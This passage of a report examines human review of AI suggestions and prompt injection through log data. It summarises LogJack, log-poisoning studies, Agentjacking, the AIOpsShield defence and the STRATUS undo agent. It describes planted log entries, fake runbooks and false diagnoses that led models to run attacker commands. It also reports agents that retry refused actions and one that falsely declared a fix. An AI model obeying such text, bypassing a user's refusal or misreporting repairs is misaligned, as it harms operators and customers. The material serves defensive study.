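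Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts and gave each 25 emails to judge. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short reason for it. The remaining 59 received the emails in the order the agent chose, but did not know AI was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible reason, and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The analysts who saw the verdicts also saw that the agent was right in about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts and about 80% of its "malicious" ones.

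| Email and AI verdict | Analysts' error | Without AI | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly marked harmless | Missed the threat | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | Raised a false alarm | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, correctly marked harmless | Raised a false alarm | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious, correctly marked malicious | Missed the threat | 18% | 12% |

About 26 of the 56 analysts who received the AI's wrong reassurance missed the threat, compared with about 9 of the 52 without AI advice. The difference for false alarms was small enough to be due to chance. In the abstract, Bono mentions only that analysts did not rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts. The missed threats matter more for infrastructure, because an assistant that proposes a change is in effect telling the engineer that the change is safe.

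The order of the emails may explain part of the effect. For analysts with AI advice, the emails marked harmless came last, while the group without AI received all emails in random order. The third group could help separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono leaves it out of the comparison of these errors.

Following the agent was also fairly sensible. Of the 20 emails it marked harmless, 19 were harmless, and the analysts with AI advice judged about four more of those 19 correctly, but their chance of missing the one malicious email rose by 29 percentage points. On these figures, the advice helps overall unless a missed threat is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm (4 ÷ 0.29). In operations, the ratio can easily be higher. Rejecting a harmless change might waste ten minutes, while approving the deletion of Cost Explorer's environment reportedly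 led to 13 hours of downtime.

Bono concludes that the agent should close emails it classifies as harmless without human review, since analysts mostly agree with it. This saves a lot of time and may be reasonable for an agent that rarely misses a threat. But analysts with AI advice caught 54% of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared, and without that review, nobody would catch them at that stage.

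In other experiments, people resisted wrong advice better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz-style questions with AI help. When a team was right at first, wrong advice misled it only 1.7% of the time. Teams were more likely to ignore good advice, and did so 3.9% of the time they could have. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of legal cases caught most of the AI's mistakes, and correct advice helped them more than wrong advice hurt them.

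*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two best answers helped considerably when the AI was right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 questions it got wrong.

Part of the difference may come from who forms an opinion first. The 1.7% figure covers only teams that already had the right answer, while an engineer who has just woken up may have no answer. An engineer with a wrong first guess is at even greater risk. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time when an AI agreed with their wrong answer. In the payment incident, an engineer who suspects a rush of customers could easily stop looking once the assistant agrees.

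Security staff worry about the same kind of mistake that Bono measured. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them from 17 organizations. The interviewees worried less about false alarms than before and more about attacks that people miss because they rely too much on a language model.

There is less evidence about software engineers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that in a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024, reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-generated fixes, because the reviewers felt responsible for checking them. An anonymous Amazon engineer, however, told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) was still calling for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among code reviewers.

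### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission for every step can easily ask too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt had contained too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

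An approval is therefore weak evidence that somebody agreed with the change. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. At Amazon, some of that pressure came from management, which, according to Engadget, had set a target for 80% of employees to use Kiro every week.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can work freely without affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act without asking inside a sandbox reduced its prompts by 84%. An engineer who previously received 100 prompts would receive 16 and could give each one more attention. But a sandbox's protection depends on correct configuration, and Amazon blamed the December outage on a misconfigured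 role.

Adding a second reviewer to make up for tired ones works better if the two make mistakes independently. If each independently missed 46% of bad changes, only about 21% would get past both. Two reviewers who read the same assistant's explanation are not independent, and in the worst case the second catches nothing that the first missed.

The second reviewer may also have nobody who can explain the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of online discussions among practitioners, found that they often complain that AI-written code comes without the reasoning behind it. Reviewers have to work out what the code is for, which makes reviews slower, less effective and more tiring. Peer review was Amazon's main remedy for the December outage, and it works best when the engineer requesting approval can explain the change without the AI's help.

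### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand, often because they consider human operators unreliable, and leave the operators to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do this job.

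People lose skills they do not practice, and they lose their detailed sense of how the system is behaving. They then have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine work. It is also hard to watch a machine attentively for long when it is nearly always right. If the company introduced the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may have no good way to tell whether a particular decision is wrong.

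The problem can go unnoticed in the first generation of supervisors, because they learned the work before it was automated. Something similar may be happening in software. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones, and attributes the difference to senior engineers being better at catching mistakes. They presumably developed that skill by writing and repairing code themselves. If assistants now do most of that work, today's junior engineers may not develop the skill as fully.

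Kalache raised this worry about on-call engineers. Direct evidence is still limited, but *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI assistance made people feel they understood the material well, although they had learned the least.

Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either running the real system by hand or using a simulator. An on-call team could have its engineers investigate some alerts without the assistant and compare notes afterwards. That would slow some investigations, so it makes sense to start with minor alerts.

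### What makes a review real

A reviewer needs evidence that is easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the wiki page, with the date somebody last confirmed it, makes checking easier, while a fluent paragraph about why a change is safe does not.

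For a repair, the approval prompt should list the resources the agent will delete or change and whether the action is reversible. "Deletes the production environment for Cost Explorer, cannot be undone" is much harder to approve by accident than a one-line command.

The reviewer also has to know what to look for. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to make people think harder about an AI's plan for a writing task. People were best at judging whether the AI had made mistakes when the software asked them to examine the AI's assumptions. In the wiki incident, the key assumption was that the wiki still described the current system. Some evidence also supports having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. An on-call engineer could write down a first guess before opening the assistant's report, although this takes time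 during an incident.

Time for careful checking is the hardest thing to provide. The Meta trial shows that such checking takes longer, and a company that introduces an assistant to speed up its response will be tempted to cut it short. For an urgent repair, it may be better to approve a small, reversible step quickly and leave the larger change until somebody has time to review it.

Refusing has to be easy as well. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. An engineer who rejects a deletion may then be asked to approve a different command with the same effect, and may give in after several rounds. After a refusal, the system should block any command with that effect and pass the task to a person.

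A company can test its reviews the way Bono tested the analysts, by planting wrong suggestions in drills where approvals don't affect production. Engineers who approved 23 of 50 wrong suggestions would do about as badly as the analysts who saw the agent's false reassurance.

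## LogJack: instructions planted in log data

The wiki page that misled Amazon's engineer was wrong by accident, but someone could also mislead an assistant on purpose. Telemetry is an easy place to do this because much of the text in a company's logs comes from outsiders.

### How outsiders get text into a log

Suppose a customer of the payment service enters a discount code that doesn't exist. The program logs an error, and the message usually includes the rejected code to help engineers find out what went wrong. The customer has then written part of a log entry without needing a password or a break-in, and could have typed a whole sentence into the same box. Text in a web address, a failed username, or the user agent (the line a browser sends to identify itself) can end up in the log the same way.

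An engineer who read the sentence would probably find it odd and move on, but a language model may do what it says, because the model receives both the log and its instructions as text. Placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction is called prompt injection. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organization that publishes guidance on software security, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

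The text of a hostile request can end up in the logs even when a firewall blocks the request. Churchill (2026), in *The firewall blocked the attack*, describes a demonstration by the security company Tenet in which a firewall refused a request and then recorded it in full. An agent reading the log followed the instructions in the request and changed the settings that direct the company's web and email traffic. One leading coding agent did this in nine of ten attempts.

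An attacker may also be able to trigger the investigation. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues sent faulty requests to three test applications. The requests put text into the telemetry and raised the error rate, and more than 100 errors in a minute set off an alert. An assistant like ARGUS, which starts work whenever an alert appears, could read the planted text soon afterwards.

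### Eight models and 32 hostile entries

In April 2026, an independent researcher measured how often models act on such text (Shah, *LogJack*, 2026). Shah wrote 32 hostile entries and 10 harmless ones and stored them in Amazon's cloud as application logs, error reports and similar records. Each hostile entry contained a command, such as one to give an account more permissions, copy data out of the company or run an outsider's program. Some crudely announced an override, while others resembled a company's own repair notes and cited runbooks that did not exist.

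The models could read the entries and request commands, which the test software recorded but never ran. Shah gave each model three prompts. One allowed it to investigate and fix problems, another told it to report and not to fix anything, and the last told it to carry out fixes directly. Under each prompt, each model had five trials per entry, for a total of 160 runs on hostile entries and 50 on harmless ones.

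| Model | Ran the planted command when allowed to fix | Ran it when told only to report | Ran a dangerous command after a harmless log, when allowed to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
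| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction to report helped nearly every model a great deal, but Llama still ran the planted command in 48 of 160 runs. Read-only tools would have prevented this.

The first two columns of figures count only exact copies of the planted command, so they miss some of the harm. When allowed to fix problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of its 160 runs, yet in 31 runs it requested a dangerous command of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised an entry as suspicious and removed the outside address the command would have sent data to. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting.

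How well the planted command was disguised made a large difference. GPT-4o did not run the command from one of the crude entries in any of five trials, but in all five trials of an entry that cited a made-up operating procedure, it ran the command. Devstral 2 also ran a planted command, and its explanation was that the logs documented the solution.

Models can request dangerous commands even without an attacker. On the harmless entries, Llama did so in 22 of 50 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9 of 50. Some of these entries were reports of resolved incidents, which listed commands that engineers had already run. In the payment incident, an agent like this might repeat last week's emergency change after reading a note about it. Opus requested dangerous commands about as often after hostile entries (25 of 160 runs) as after harmless ones, but in 14 of those 25 runs it requested the attacker's command.

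Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and did not validate the patterns, so some of the commands flagged as dangerous may have been reasonable repairs. The test also gave the models wide freedom to run commands, and Shah describes the results as an upper bound for assistants with narrower tools.

LogJack can't show how today's models would do, because newer models have appeared since April, and two of the eight it tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were already more than a year old by then. Later tests by Tenet suggest the problem has not gone away. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack that Tenet disclosed in June 2026. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from programs. Sentry accepts reports from anyone with a key, which websites publish in their own code, so an outsider can submit a fake error with a fake solution. When a developer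 asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent ran the attacker's command with the developer's permissions. Tenet reports a success rate of 85% in controlled tests and says it hijacked Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

That is far above the Claude models' results in LogJack. The Next Web doesn't give the models or the number of trials, so the two tests are hard to compare, but a good LogJack score may not carry over to a different agent. The agents ran the code even when Tenet's prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. That instruction is harder to follow than LogJack's "do not fix anything", because the agent has to work out which data is untrusted while still making repairs.

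### Zero out of 160

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but 160 runs can't show that it never would. Let p be the chance that it runs the command in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of 160 clean runs is (1 − p)^160. The 95% interval that Shah reports ends at the value of p for which this chance is 2.5%:

(1 − p)^160 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/160) ≈ 0.023

The true success rate could therefore be as high as 2.3% of hostile entries, though it may be much lower. Sending requests takes an attacker almost no effort, and at a rate of 2.3%, an attacker who got the assistant to read 100 entries would have about a 90% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.977^100).

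Even this bound is optimistic. The formula treats the runs as 160 separate pieces of evidence, but there were only 32 different entries, each repeated five times. Repeats tend to come out alike, as GPT-4o's did. If a model always responded to an entry in the same way, the four extra trials would add nothing, and the calculation would have to use 32 instead of 160:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/32) ≈ 0.109

That is about 109 per 1,000. A fair bound lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much the repeats varied.

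Both figures also hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. One person wrote all 32 entries in advance, but an attacker trying to mislead a particular company's assistant can keep rewriting an entry until it works. Shah cites earlier research in which attackers who adapted their text in this way got past all eight defences it tested.

### Misleading an assistant that only explains

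An L1 assistant can't run a planted command, but planted text can still change what it tells the engineer. Pandey and Bhujang tested this in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), using logs of attempted break-ins. They gave GPT-4o mini no tools and asked it to summarise each entry, classify it as harmless or malicious, or recommend a response.

LogJack tested four kinds of planted text: an order to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim of authority, a fake end to the log followed by a verdict, and an order disguised as encoded data. Each combination of text type, task and defence had 120 malicious entries.

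| Task | What counted as a successful attack | Average, no defence | Most effective text, no defence | Average, strongest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The summary omits or plays down the break-in, or accepts the planted verdict | 38% | 96% | 16% |
| Classification | The model labels the break-in harmless | 21% | 68% | 12% |
| Recommended response | The model recommends no action | 21% | 39% | 8% |

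Summaries were the most vulnerable. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since there are more ways to spoil a summary than a label. The same is true in practice, where a summary can mislead an engineer without saying anything false. In the 96% case, none of the summaries explicitly labelled the break-in harmless. They left it out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so software that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

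Telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, the best-known form of prompt injection, never changed a classification. A company that tests its assistant only this way will probably conclude that the assistant is safe.

Clearly marking the log fields as untrusted data cut the success rate of false authority claims in classification from 68% to 15%. When Pandey and Bhujang also limited the model to a few fixed answers, the rate rose to 33%. Limiting the answers prevents strange output, but only after the model has read the false claim.

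The study tested one small model on synthetic logs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current assistant would behave. The order of the three tasks may also differ for other models. Still, the study gives a good reason not to assume that an assistant is safe because it only writes summaries, especially since engineers often accept a machine's reassurance.

Researchers also found this weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist, a commercial Google Cloud assistant that can summarise a customer's logs. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) reports that an outsider could put text into those logs through the user agent, and that the summary could then show the engineer a link to a fraudulent page. The engineer would see the planted text only by opening the details of the entry. Google responded by no longer showing clickable links in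 log summaries, but this does not prevent the model from repeating other false statements from the log.

A case involving Grafana, the monitoring tool that ARGUS queries, is more contested. According to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, the security company Noma got Grafana's assistant to request an image from an outside server, with private data included in the request. Noma says the attack needed no action from a user. Grafana Labs, which has fixed the flaw, says a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the log, even after it had warned about them. It also says nobody is known to have used the flaw in a real attack. The companies agree that text in a log could lead to a leak. To leak the data, the assistant only had to fetch an image, which required no permission to change anything.

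### A false cause instead of an order

The log entries in LogJack contained commands, but Pasquini and colleagues found that a false diagnosis can be more effective than a command. In a comparison test, they planted commands that used ten standard prompt-injection phrases. None worked against an agent running GPT-4o, which reported the text as an attack in just over half of the runs.

The main attack instead planted a plausible explanation of the errors and a matching repair. The agent's job is to find a cause and a fix, and the planted text offered both. The repairs would have weakened the system by adding an untrustworthy source of software, installing an old version with a known security hole, or turning off a protection. The applications had no problems except the errors that the attack produced.

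Pasquini and colleagues combined three applications, two kinds of agent, two models and three harmful repairs, and ran each combination five times, for 180 trials. The agent proposed or carried out the attacker's repair in 90% of them. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, did so less often than GPT-4o, in 84% of trials compared with 96%. A language model scored the trials, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 they checked by hand. They first published these results in August 2025, so both models are now old.

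The attack was least successful against a hotel booking application, where outsiders could influence only the web addresses recorded in traces. Encoding garbled much of the text, but the attack still succeeded in 82% of the trials.

Installing an older version was the most successful of the three repairs, at 93%. The correct repair for the payment incident is also to go back to an older version, so a planted entry that recommended a rollback would look much like the right answer. If the company had approved rollbacks in advance, an L4 assistant could carry one out with nobody watching. The approval should therefore cover only a return to the release immediately before the current one, because an outsider can't choose which release that is.

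The agents also made the false explanations more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the exact version of the company's web server, which the attacker could not have known, and added it to the attacker's explanation. An engineer reviewing the repair would see this accurate detail next to the false cause and might reasonably assume that the agent had checked the explanation.

### Removing what outsiders wrote

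Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that sanitises telemetry by removing everything an outsider could have written, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. They assume an investigation rarely needs what is removed. The method relies on the regular structure of telemetry. An application may log millions of failed logins, but each message has the same form and only a few details change.

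Before the assistant goes into use, the software works out which details outsiders control:

1. It sends a unique, harmless marker to every input of the application that it can find.
2. It searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that an outsider can write to.
3. A language model drafts a template for each of these messages, which separates the outsider's text from the fixed wording, the time and the error code. Engineers should check the templates.

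From then on, the software replaces the outsider's text with a label before the model receives the message. For example, the username in a failed login becomes "User#12", and the same name always gets the same label. The assistant can still tell that one user failed to log in 400 times, and engineers can still read the original log.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. They also tested the agent on 12 ordinary tasks, three times each, to see whether the missing text made it worse at its job. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it.

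Two limits of the test make the second result less reassuring. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time with or without the defence, so the defence could not lower its score on them. The tasks also came from only two faults, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a customer typed, as some real faults do. If the payment service crashed whenever a discount code contained an accented letter, the discount code would be the best clue, but the assistant would receive only a label. A label that also gave the length of the text and the kinds of characters in it might preserve the clue, though it would let an outsider control a little of what the model reads.

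Sanitization also depends on how complete the setup was. If a new release adds a message that includes customer input, no template covers it until somebody runs the setup again, so it makes sense to run the setup with every release, like other tests.

It can't help with text that reaches the assistant another way, such as a runbook that an attacker has edited. Stored lessons are a particular risk for a system like Kiro's, which adds them to later investigations. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by the Google engineers Shah and Kathrotia (2026), cites a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites. The paper recommends that the software around the model label each piece of text with its source and keep the label when a model summarises or stores the text. The label has to come from the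 software, because an attacker can easily write "source: internal runbook" in a log message.

### What each defence stops and misses

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Well-known phrases, such as an order to ignore instructions | Text that looks like an ordinary log message |
| Sanitization | Outsiders' text in every field covered by a template | New or overlooked fields, edited runbooks, and clues in customer input |
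| Read-only tools | Any change made by the assistant | False reports, leaks, and changes by an engineer who believes the report |
| Approval of writes | Changes that the reviewer recognises as wrong | A plausible repair with a convincing explanation |
| Checks on proposed commands | Every command of a forbidden kind | A permitted command that is wrong in this case |

Input filters, which scan text for prompt injection before the model reads it, did worst. In LogJack, Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 hostile entries, Google's caught none, and an open-source filter caught 1 but also flagged a harmless entry. Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls. The other filters could detect the same planted text once Shah removed the surrounding timestamps, service names and error messages. In experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, two filters caught none of the false diagnoses, and the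 best caught 15%.

Checking the commands a model proposes is easier than filtering log entries for malicious instructions, which can take almost any form. However the attacker disguises the entry, the harmful command has to appear in the model's request before anything happens, and there are fewer ways to write a command that gives an account more permissions. Shah suggests allowing read commands, requiring approval for writes, and blocking both permission changes and general-purpose shell commands, which can do almost anything. These rules would apply even if nobody noticed the planted text. They would also stop many of the dangerous commands that Llama and Opus requested after reading harmless logs.

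Shah reports that checking commands worked in part, but gives no detection rate to compare with the filters' 1 in 32. The argument for such checks is therefore stronger than the measured evidence. The checks also work best as ordinary code, because a second language model reviewing the commands may have to read the same log, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that planted text can target that model too.

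Restricting the kinds of command the assistant may run doesn't ensure that a permitted repair is the right one. If restarts are allowed, an attacker can cause an outage by getting the assistant to restart the payment service every few minutes. A limit on how often the assistant may restart a service would contain that attack. A person who approves each restart might stop it sooner, but only if they check the cause in data that an outsider can't write, such as the deployment record or the memory metric.

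Read-only tools give the firmest guarantee because they don't depend on anyone recognising the attack. An attack could still mislead the engineer through the assistant's report, and data could still leak if the assistant can contact outside servers or display links and images from them. Blocking those connections has little downside, since an investigation of the payment service rarely needs outside content.

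## STRATUS: automatic repairs that can be undone

A read-only assistant can't break the service, but somebody else has to make the repair. STRATUS makes repairs without asking a person, which puts it at L4. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) assumed that a language model will sometimes choose a bad repair, so their system compares the health of the service before and after each attempt. If the service has got worse, the system undoes its changes and tries something else.

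STRATUS is a research system from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, and its published results come from test systems, not production.

### Two agents that read and two that write

STRATUS divides the work among four agents:

- The detection agent notices a failure and records how bad it is.
- The diagnosis agent looks for the faulty component and the cause. It starts from the traces of failed requests and the last service each one reached.
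- The mitigation agent plans a repair, breaks it into commands and runs them.
- The undo agent reverses those commands if the repair fails.

The detection and diagnosis agents can only read from the system. The mitigation and undo agents can change it, but never at the same time, because ordinary code decides which agent runs next.

Before each change, STRATUS saves a description of the part of the system it is about to alter. To undo a repair, the undo agent restores the saved descriptions in reverse order, which requires no judgment. This suits Kubernetes, where engineers describe the arrangement they want, such as three copies of a given version of a program, and the software creates it, so restoring the old description usually restores the old arrangement.

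STRATUS also checks each command before running it. It rejects some destructive commands, such as deleting a namespace, and makes others recoverable, such as by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also rejects chained commands, because simple commands are easier to check than arbitrary scripts, and commands that wait for typed input. Without these checks, 10.5% of the commands from OpenAI's GPT-4o would have made the agent hang.

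### Transactional Non-Regression

To decide whether a repair has made things worse, STRATUS gives each state s of the system a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ × A + w₂ × V + w₃ × L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of violated service-level agreements (promises to customers about reliability), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. A complete outage has infinite severity.

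The mitigation agent works in transactions, groups of commands that STRATUS keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. STRATUS records the current state, s_before.
2. The mitigation agent runs its commands, which lead to a new state, s_after.
3. If μ(s_after) ≤ μ(s_before), STRATUS keeps the changes.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent restores s_before, and the mitigation agent can try another repair.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting safety property Transactional Non-Regression. If s₀ is the state in which the detection agent found the failure, every state s outside a transaction satisfies

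μ(s) ≤ μ(s₀)

In words, STRATUS never leaves the service in a worse state than it found it. The property depends on three assumptions:

- **Writer exclusivity:** only one agent at a time can change the system.
- **Faithful undo:** the undo agent restores the earlier state exactly.
- **Bounded risk window:** a transaction contains at most K commands. STRATUS uses K = 20.

In the proof, severity starts at μ(s₀), and reading doesn't change the system. A transaction that STRATUS keeps can't have raised the severity, and undoing a transaction returns the system to a state that already met the limit.

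The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, the agent turns off every copy of a service, installs a faulty program image and turns three copies back on. Severity goes from 15 to 24 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The other agents only observe a severity of 15, but customers are affected while it is higher.

### The payment incident, with undo

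Suppose all three weights are 1. When STRATUS detects the payment incident, there are three alerts (slow payments, slow checkout and checkout errors) and two violated agreements, so the severity is 5.

The diagnosis agent mistakes the retries for a rush of customers, and the mitigation agent doubles the payment service from three copies to six. Each new copy opens connections to the database, which soon reaches its limit. Some payments fail outright, which sets off two more alerts and raises the severity to 7. Since 7 is more than 5, the undo agent returns the service to three copies.

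On the second attempt, the agents check memory use, see that it began to climb with the release, and reinstall the previous version. Payments recover, the severity falls to 0 and STRATUS keeps the change. The wrong diagnosis has prolonged the problem by a few minutes.

If the second attempt had been a restart, though, the severity would also have fallen to 0, and STRATUS would have kept the restart and stopped with the faulty release still running. Non-regression only requires that a repair not make the measured severity worse, so a repair can meet it without removing the cause.

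The score can also improve when a change does more harm than good. With equal weights, a change that clears three minor alerts but stops customers in one country from paying might count as an improvement. An agent that could silence alerts would lower the severity without repairing anything. STRATUS partly guards against this by checking more than the score. Before it declares success, the alert has to clear, user requests have to succeed, and the components have to be healthy.

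### When somebody else is making changes

The lock that enforces writer exclusivity applies only to STRATUS's own agents. An engineer, a deployment pipeline or an automatic scaling program can still change the same service.

Suppose STRATUS saves the description of the payment service at 14:02, including the faulty version, and adds copies of the service. At 14:04 the on-call engineer reinstalls the previous version by hand. At 14:05 STRATUS finds that the severity has risen, perhaps because the database is still out of connections, and restores the description from 14:02, which reinstalls the faulty version. A company using such a system would need a lock that also covers people and pipelines, or at least a check that nothing else has changed since STRATUS saved the description.

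The proof has a related gap because it assumes that the system does not change while the agents are only reading. Real failures can get worse on their own. As the payment service's memory fills up, the severity can rise above its starting value while STRATUS is still reading traces. The property is better understood as a limit on the harm from the agents' own changes. Even that harm is hard to measure, because a harmful change can look like an improvement if customer traffic falls at the same time.

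### When undo is not faithful

Restoring a description of the system doesn't restore everything that happened in the meantime.

| Action | What an undo can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Change the number of copies | The old number | Requests that failed in between |
| Restart a program | A running copy with the same settings | The contents of its memory, including evidence of the cause |
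| Install an older version | The newer version | Data that the older version misread or damaged |
| Delete stored data | The data, if there is a backup | Anything written since the backup |
| Send an email or charge a card | Nothing | The message or the charge |

The company can only make up for the last kind of action with another action, such as a correction or a refund. Many actions in a payment service are of this kind. If a restart interrupts the program after it has charged a card but before it has recorded the order, the customer may try again and pay twice, and restoring the service from its saved description will not refund the extra charge.

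Chen and colleagues say that perfect undo is still difficult in practice when a repair affects an application's own data or systems outside the cluster, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command. The formal rule also requires an undo after a complete outage, but the undo agent can't carry it out if Kubernetes itself is down.

It therefore makes sense to decide before an incident which actions count as reversible. For example, an agent could be allowed to change the number of copies of a service on its own, but have to call a person before running any command that deletes data or contacts a customer.

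### When one command does all the damage

The "bounded risk window" assumption limits only the number of commands, not the harm they can do. A single command can reduce the payment service to zero copies.

The researchers chose the step limit based on success rates. STRATUS solved none of the AIOpsLab problems with a limit of three steps and about 54% with a limit of ten, and the improvement levelled off after 15. This is a reasonable way to choose how long an agent may work, but it has little to do with how much damage the agent can do.

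STRATUS can retry up to nine times, so one incident could expose customers to ten failed repairs, each ending with the severity back where it started. Capping the harm during these repairs would require other limits, such as a minimum number of running copies, a maximum share of customers affected, or an immediate undo if the severity passes a threshold during the transaction.

### AIOpsLab and ITBench

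The researchers tested STRATUS in two environments where agents can break things safely. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) describes the simpler one. This environment runs a working application, such as a hotel booking site or a social network, and sends it artificial customer requests. It then injects a fault, for example by pointing a service at the wrong network port. The agent gets a description of the problem and a list of permitted calls. A program checks each call the agent makes, runs it and returns the result. STRATUS attempted 13 repair problems there.

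*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers security compliance and cloud costs as well as outages. Its 42 outage scenarios come from incidents in IBM's own products, recreated in environments such as a demonstration online shop monitored with Prometheus, Grafana and Loki. One scenario, a memory leak from a cache that grows exponentially, resembles the payment incident, but a restart that cleared the alert would count as a repair.

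In the original tests, an agent using GPT-4o repaired 11.4% of the outage scenarios and none of the hard ones. Results varied between runs, with the agent repairing one scenario in six of ten tries and another in two of ten. The agent did much better when it had traces. It repaired only 2.9% of the half of the scenarios without them, which implies about 20% of the other half.

A recent ITBench score may not measure repairs, because Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* uses saved snapshots of incidents and tests only whether a model can identify the cause.

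Several of STRATUS's developers also worked on these benchmarks. That doesn't invalidate the results, but the team probably knew the tests better than outsiders would.

### Success comes from trying again

All of the agents in this table used GPT-4o. ReAct and Flash are two other agents that come with AIOpsLab.

| Agent | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 23.1% (3) | Not tested |
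| Flash | 38.5% (5) | Not tested |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% (6) | 9.2% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% (2) | 11.1% (2) |
| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% (3) | 50.0% (9) |
| STRATUS, retries with undo | 69.2% (9) | 50.0% (9) |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved three more problems than the next best agent, but with only one attempt it did worse than all three competitors. Its lead came entirely from retrying, and retries helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed repair. Without undo, STRATUS had to fix both the original fault and whatever its last attempt had broken. Chen and colleagues didn't give the other agents the same ability to undo and retry, so nobody knows whether the rest of STRATUS's design contributed anything.

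On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the nine problems that STRATUS solved, restarting the failing pods was enough, because the injected fault did not come back. In these eight problems, about 44% of the commands that changed the system were errors of the kind that STRATUS detected and corrected on a later attempt, such as switching to a program image whose name the model had made up.

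In one AIOpsLab run, a retry let the agent recover from a wrong diagnosis. Somebody had redeployed the hotel booking site without a storage setting, so its databases could not start. The agent followed an error message to Consul, a directory that services use to find each other. Along the way it retrieved a list of pods that showed six databases waiting to start, but it didn't investigate them. It declared that it had found the root cause and submitted its solution without changing anything. The test then sent 117 requests to the site, and all of them failed. After those failures, the agent read the log of another service, which could not reach its database, and traced the problem to storage. It solved the problem after 14 minutes.

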